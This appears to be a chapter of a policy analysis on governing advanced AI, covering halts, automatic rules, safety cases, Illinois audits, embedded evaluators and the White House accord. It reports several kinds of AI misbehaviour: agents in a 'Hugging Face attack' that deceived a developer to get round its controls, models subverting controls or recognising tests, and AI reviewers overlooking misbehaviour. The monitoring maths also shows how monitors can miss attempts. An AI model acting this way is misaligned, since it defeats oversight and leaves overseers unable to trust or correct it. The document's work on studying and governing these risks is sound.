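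This is a strong reply to anyone who would rather see a single company or country win. It is weaker against Casper and Barak, who want AI and authority over it spread among many people. If they could achieve that, the race would concentrate much less power than MIRI fears, and the treaty's inspectors and air strikes would be harder to justify. MIRI's case also has some internal tension, because its researchers think nobody could control a superintelligence built with present methods, and so consider a tyrant who commands one unlikely. They expect everyone to die instead, which is their main reason for wanting a ban.

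### Whether weak institutions could enforce a halt

The case for a halt relies on the claim that institutions are too slow, too poorly informed and too easily captured to govern AI. The same weaknesses may prevent them from maintaining a lasting halt, which would require them to find hidden chips, judge research, resist lobbying and keep rival states in agreement.

Earlier treaties give the objection some support. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and has probably kept the number of nuclear states low. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea withdrew and then tested one. The world has survived those four failures, but a single failure under the draft AI treaty could be irreversible. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ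 tens of thousands of people. The convention had no inspectors, so a treaty with them should do better, but the case shows how large a project a determined government can hide.

A halt also has to keep working, since even a 1% chance each year that somebody secretly builds a superintelligence adds up to about 26% over 30 years.

Supporters answer that prohibiting development is simpler than supervising it. A regulator supervising superintelligence would have to decide whether a system was safe, perhaps while the system was trying to deceive the regulator, whereas an inspector enforcing a halt would mostly have to find large data centres and check what their chips were doing. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with as few as 10,000 H100s, and that it is much easier to check that nobody is training a new model than that nobody is misusing an existing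 one.

So the argument from weak institutions does not simply defeat itself, because an agency can be good enough to count chips without being good enough to understand a superintelligence. A halt may also leave more time to correct mistakes. If a supervisor wrongly approves a superintelligence, the mistake may be final at once. A country that breaks a halt still has to build the system, so others may have time to stop it. How much time they have depends on how many chips the country already has. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments dismantled existing chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this because people would lose the use of today's AI.

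The task would become harder over time, however. Large data centres are easy to find, but sites with fewer than 100 chips may be quite hard to detect, and better AI methods would make those small sites more important every year. Officials would also have to distinguish forbidden research from permitted research, such as work on medical diagnosis, and training from ordinary use. Regulators are said to make such technical judgements badly. Companies that lost billions of dollars would have strong reasons to dispute these judgements, and after ten years without a serious incident, many voters might agree with the companies.

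The advantage of prohibition is therefore greatest at the start. Institutions could maintain a halt of a few years, begun while training still needs huge data centres, much more easily than one lasting 30 years. A short halt helps only if people use the time well, and Scher and colleagues warn that even five years might not be enough to solve alignment.

The objection applies to more than a halt. Barnett argues that governments would need largely the same machinery to slow AI down or steer it as to stop it, because in each case they would have to know who was training what and be confident that their rivals were complying. Anyone who thinks institutions are too weak for a halt should therefore doubt that they could strictly regulate the most advanced models worldwide. Relying on lawsuits and company reports would avoid this difficulty but provide much less assurance of safety.

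Barnett would have governments locate existing chips, build location trackers into new ones, keep chip production in a few countries and require developers to report what their models can do, but he does not ask for a halt to development now. Even fairly weak institutions could begin most of this work, and it would be useful whether or not a halt followed. The work becomes harder the longer governments wait, because unrecorded chips keep spreading to more owners and countries.

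## Making institutions more capable

Inspecting chips, rehearsing emergencies and supervising developers all require competent institutions, so people who disagree about a halt can still agree that governments need to get better at these tasks. Many of the weaknesses look repairable. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* calls for deeper technical expertise, policies that officials can revise quickly, and better forecasting. But each repair fixes only some weaknesses, and some repairs take years.

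### Rules that take effect automatically

A legislature can save time by deciding in advance which rules will apply if AI becomes more dangerous. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) proposes rules that apply automatically once AI reaches certain abilities. Strict requirements would begin at once if progress were fast and would relax if it slowed. Someone who expects slow progress can support such a law, because its strictest parts might never apply.

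For example, a law might cover any model that can break into a well-defended network in at least one in ten simulated attempts. The model's developer would have to protect the weights against foreign spies and get a regulator's permission to release it. Legislators might take three years to pass the law, but its requirements could then apply within days of a test. The law would not fix a shortage of people who can run the test, and a model that recognises tests might never trigger the requirements.

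The plan also called for governments to prepare to license the most capable systems, and for companies to publish if-then commitments until the laws were ready. Companies made such commitments in their frontier safety policies, though Anthropic later dropped its promise to pause. Three US states have since passed safety laws for large AI developers, with Illinois joining California and New York in July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

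The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, requires large developers to publish how they decide whether a model could be catastrophic and what safeguards they then apply. The state can fine a developer that breaks its own rules, but the developer still writes those rules and can later weaken them if it publishes a justification within 30 days.

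None of this amounts to a licence. In Illinois, from January 2027, a large developer must file a statement and pay a fee before it builds or runs one of the largest models. The statement covers names, addresses and owners, but does not have to include evidence that the model is safe.

### From a claim to a decision

Safety cases address the shortage of expertise by giving developers more of the work. Bengio and colleagues doubted that governments could quickly learn to evaluate advanced AI, so they wanted developers to prove that their plans keep risk within limits the government sets. A developer would make its case with claims that evidence could refute. The government would hire experts to examine the case and hold the developer liable if a claim later proved false.

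Work that began at OpenAI in November 2026 covers much of what one such case would need. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors. The table turns the four areas Apollo will examine into parts of a single claim, that a model does not secretly work against its developer when staff use it. It also adds evidence that could support each part.

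| Part of the claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| Training does not reward subversion | Training data, and copies of the model saved during training |
| Tests would reveal a tendency to subvert | Results from models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave |
| The model does not attempt subversion in daily use | Records of its work, and of every time staff intervened |
| Monitors could detect it planning subversion | Staged attempts that the monitors have to find |

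Imagine that the developer submits records of 60,000 working sessions in which its monitor found no subversion. A reviewer stages 200 attempts and the monitor catches 190 of them, or 95%. The reviewer can then be 95% confident that the true rate of attempts is below

3 / (60,000 × 0.95) ≈ 1 in 19,000 sessions.

If staff run a million sessions a month, there could still be about 50 attempts, of which the monitor would miss two or three. The reviewer would also ask whether the staged attempts resemble real ones. If the monitor catches only half of the real attempts, there could be 100 a month, and it would miss 50 of them.

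The evidence therefore does not support the claim that the model never attempts subversion. The decision-maker could refuse permission, ask for more records, or limit the model to work that keeps it away from the company's training systems. OpenAI makes this decision itself, but under the plan of Bengio and colleagues, a regulator could refuse permission.

Reviewing a case properly takes a lot of skilled work. Apollo Research has assigned six people to its study for four months. A regulator that examined 20 models a year at the same depth would need 40 specialists for this one question.

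### What governments have built

| Body | Resources | Legal powers |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in 2025 | Tests models only with the developer's agreement |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | About $10 million from Congress for its predecessor in 2024 | Tests models only with the developer's agreement |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025 | Since August 2026, can demand documents, evaluate models, seek their withdrawal and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue |

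The UK institute grew out of a task force the government set up in 2023. It recruited researchers from leading AI companies within months, partly by paying more than the civil service usually does. This is good evidence that a government can fix a shortage of expertise quickly if it wants to.

The EU's office has stronger powers, but they took effect more than five years after the Commission's first proposal. Its staff have many duties besides testing the most advanced models, and most leading developers are outside the EU.

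O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, reports that US President Trump signed an order on AI oversight on 2 June, less than two weeks after postponing the signing of a similar one. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the result as a voluntary scheme for the government to examine advanced models before their public release. An order can take effect much sooner than a law, but the same president or the next one can cancel it just as quickly.

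### The audit in Illinois

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of AI developers. The law covers companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The governor signed it in July 2026, but the audits don't start until January 2028. If the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow about 23-fold in those 18 months.

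The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. These rules are sensible, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. If a harsh report raises the chance that a client leaves by 30 percentage points, and the client would have paid $10 million over the next five years by staying, the report costs the auditor $3 million in expected revenue.

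Esther Duflo and three other economists tested a remedy for this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Illinois could try something similar, since it already plans to charge developers for the cost of administering the law.

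Auditors will mainly check whether a developer has followed the law and its own published rules, so a company with weak rules could pass. If an auditor finds a violation, the developer must publish a redacted report within 30 days, and the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeated violation. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in $3 million about every half hour. The Illinois General Assembly's text has no clause that stops a model after a bad audit.

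An unfavorable report might still frighten customers or help another government bring a case. California has already sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

Illinois also requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, far sooner than the twelve weeks it took to tell Australia. But the definition mostly covers incidents that injure or kill people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The Hugging Face attack would count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get round its controls in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which lawyers could dispute at length. The break-in at the Medicare portal would probably not count.

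Even this modest law was hard to pass. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) recounts that New York passed a similar audit rule, then quietly removed it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. The industry also fought the Illinois law, though Anthropic and OpenAI did not. Reforms that can reduce companies' influence over regulators must first pass despite that influence.

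### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies can give outsiders access without waiting for a law to require it. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to host embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access much like an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Outsiders used to test models mostly after they were finished, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because it arose much earlier in development. Tests of finished models also reveal little about whether a company's monitors cover all its models or how its staff react to an alarm. OpenAI's staff had seen improvised message boards and internet access weeks before the attack, so an evaluator with access to those staff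 might have learned more than from any test of the finished model.

METR had started work at Anthropic by 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly dispute a redaction but may not reveal the redacted material.

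Anthropic gives its other evaluators less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, is checking one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Reuters reported earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

OpenAI announced its first evaluators on 16 November. Besides Apollo, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week check of how well the company's alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour.

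Many safety researchers thought this fell far short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that nobody can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answers that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but also thinks the pilot does not keep the promise.

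The developers choose all these evaluators. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly and has discussed pilots in which nonprofits would use their own money. Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. Nonprofits avoid that conflict, but they can afford fewer people.

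Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as something evaluators need. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year. That is more than twice the annual budget of the UK's institute.

If an embedded evaluator finds something alarming, the main result is publicity. The company still decides whether to stop training or withhold a model. Publicity can matter a great deal when politicians are already angry, as they were in 2026, but less once attention has faded.

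### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers: technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the company's board that makes sure problems get fixed. If all four worked, a warning like the one OpenAI's staff saw in June could reach people with the authority to act by several routes.

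The one-page accord names no auditor, sets no common test and creates no new legal duties. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Trump called it "morally binding" and that some of it could later become law. A board committee that finds a serious fault has to weigh safety against the company's profits, so the accord improves companies' knowledge of their own failures much more than it changes their incentives.

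The accord has still had some effect. OpenAI said that its November assessments supported its commitments under the accord. Trump also announced a federal task force on AI, due to report on risks and opportunities within 120 days, by early February 2027. The voluntary measures are the easiest for a company to abandon, but they took only weeks to begin, while the Illinois audits will take a year and a half and the EU's powers took more than five years.

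### Using AI to improve institutions

AI may be able to help institutions keep up with advances in AI. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), a Forethought paper by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, makes this case. It describes tools that would improve people's judgement, tools that would help rivals negotiate and verify agreements, and tools for particular dangers, such as software that automates AI safety research. It argues that people can get the most useful tools into use sooner by collecting the right data, spending computing power on them and helping institutions adopt them.

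Anthropic's search of 141,006 test runs shows how AI could help officials. At ten minutes per run, one person would need about 13 years of full-time work to read them all. An AI system could read them in days. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless runs and had a 10% chance of missing each of the six real break-ins, officials would have about 1,400 false alarms to check. At half an hour each, that would take one person about five months, or ten people about two weeks. Officials would almost certainly find at least one break-in, but would have only about a 53% chance of finding all six.

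Governments have been slow to adopt such tools. Vaintrob's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) warns that the US federal government is falling behind private companies, which could leave it unable to respond to dangers from AI. A government that waits may also install systems hastily in a crisis, without time to check them. But Vaintrob thinks careless adoption now could backfire, because the systems might be unsafe or somebody might use them to subvert the government's decisions.

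In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse explain why making institutions more capable is urgent. They think AI could bring about a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. At ten times the normal speed, a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962, which lasted 13 days, would be over in about 31 hours. They accept that people can leave some problems until better AI will help to solve them, but people need to address others sooner because the decisive events may happen before that help arrives.

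### Getting the tools in time

A tool can prevent a disaster only if an institution is using it before the dangerous ability appears. If the technology behind the tool is ready at time *t*, building the tool takes *b*, adopting it takes *a*, and the dangerous ability arrives at time *d*, the condition is

*t* + *b* + *a* < *d*.

The table applies this to an imaginary tool for checking safety cases, with all figures in months from today.

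| | Slow adoption | Faster adoption | Faster adoption, AI progress twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology is ready | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Time to build the tool | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Time to adopt it | 24 | 9 | 9 |
| Tool is in use | 42 | 27 | 18 |
| Dangerous ability arrives | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| Result | 12 months late | 3 months early | 3 months late |

Faster AI progress brings both useful AI tools and the dangers of AI sooner, but it does little to speed up the procurement offices that buy those tools for institutions. An institution that succeeds at today's pace of progress could therefore fail at a faster pace, even if it works just as well as it does now.

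Before the tool exists, officials can approve suppliers, settle who may see which data and train staff on weaker versions. If doing this early saved six of the nine months in the last column, the tool would be in use by month 12, three months before the danger. Delaying the dangerous ability would also help, which is one reason somebody might want both a short pause and better institutions.

The condition is hardest to meet when the same advance produces both the tool and the danger. If a model can find weaknesses in a power grid's software, for instance, giving defenders early access to it matters more than building a separate tool.

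### Relying on the systems under review

An institution that uses AI to judge AI may come to depend on the systems it is supposed to judge. If a regulator used one company's model to review that company's next model, both might share the same fault, or the reviewing model might deliberately overlook the new model's misbehaviour. Bengio and colleagues warned that more capable systems can produce false but compelling output, which would be especially harmful in a safety case. Officials who relied on an AI reviewer for years might also lose the skill to notice its failures.

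Narrower tools would avoid much of this danger. A program can compare a data centre's electricity use with its declared training runs without being able to understand arguments or make plans. People can inspect a simple program, and it has no goals that could lead it to favour one company. For tasks that need a more general system, a regulator could use models from several suppliers, plant known faults to test whether the models find them, and have people check a random sample of the results without using AI.

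These precautions have limits. If a tool finds 95 of 100 planted faults, officials learn only how well it finds the kinds of faults they thought to plant. Models from different companies may also share weaknesses, because developers train them on similar data with similar methods. And a narrow tool cannot determine whether an alignment method will still work on a far more capable system. AI could therefore help regulators with much of their routine work before anyone could safely trust it with that judgment.

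Developers will usually have better AI tools than regulators, and get them sooner. They build the models, use them internally before anyone else and don't have to go through a procurement process. If AI's abilities double every four months and a regulator is a year behind, the developer's systems are eight times as capable by that measure. If the doubling time falls to two months, the same delay makes them 64 times as capable.

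A regulator doesn't always need to match the developer's expertise. A law could also require developers to give regulators access to internal models as soon as their own staff get it. OpenAI's pilot is a small step in that direction because it lets evaluators use some of the sensitive tools that its researchers use.

Regulators could also bar anyone from training or using a dangerous model until they had accepted the developer's safety case. The developer's better tools would then help it prepare the case, but would not let it go ahead while the regulator was still reading. Neither the UK's institute nor its US counterpart has the authority to impose that wait.
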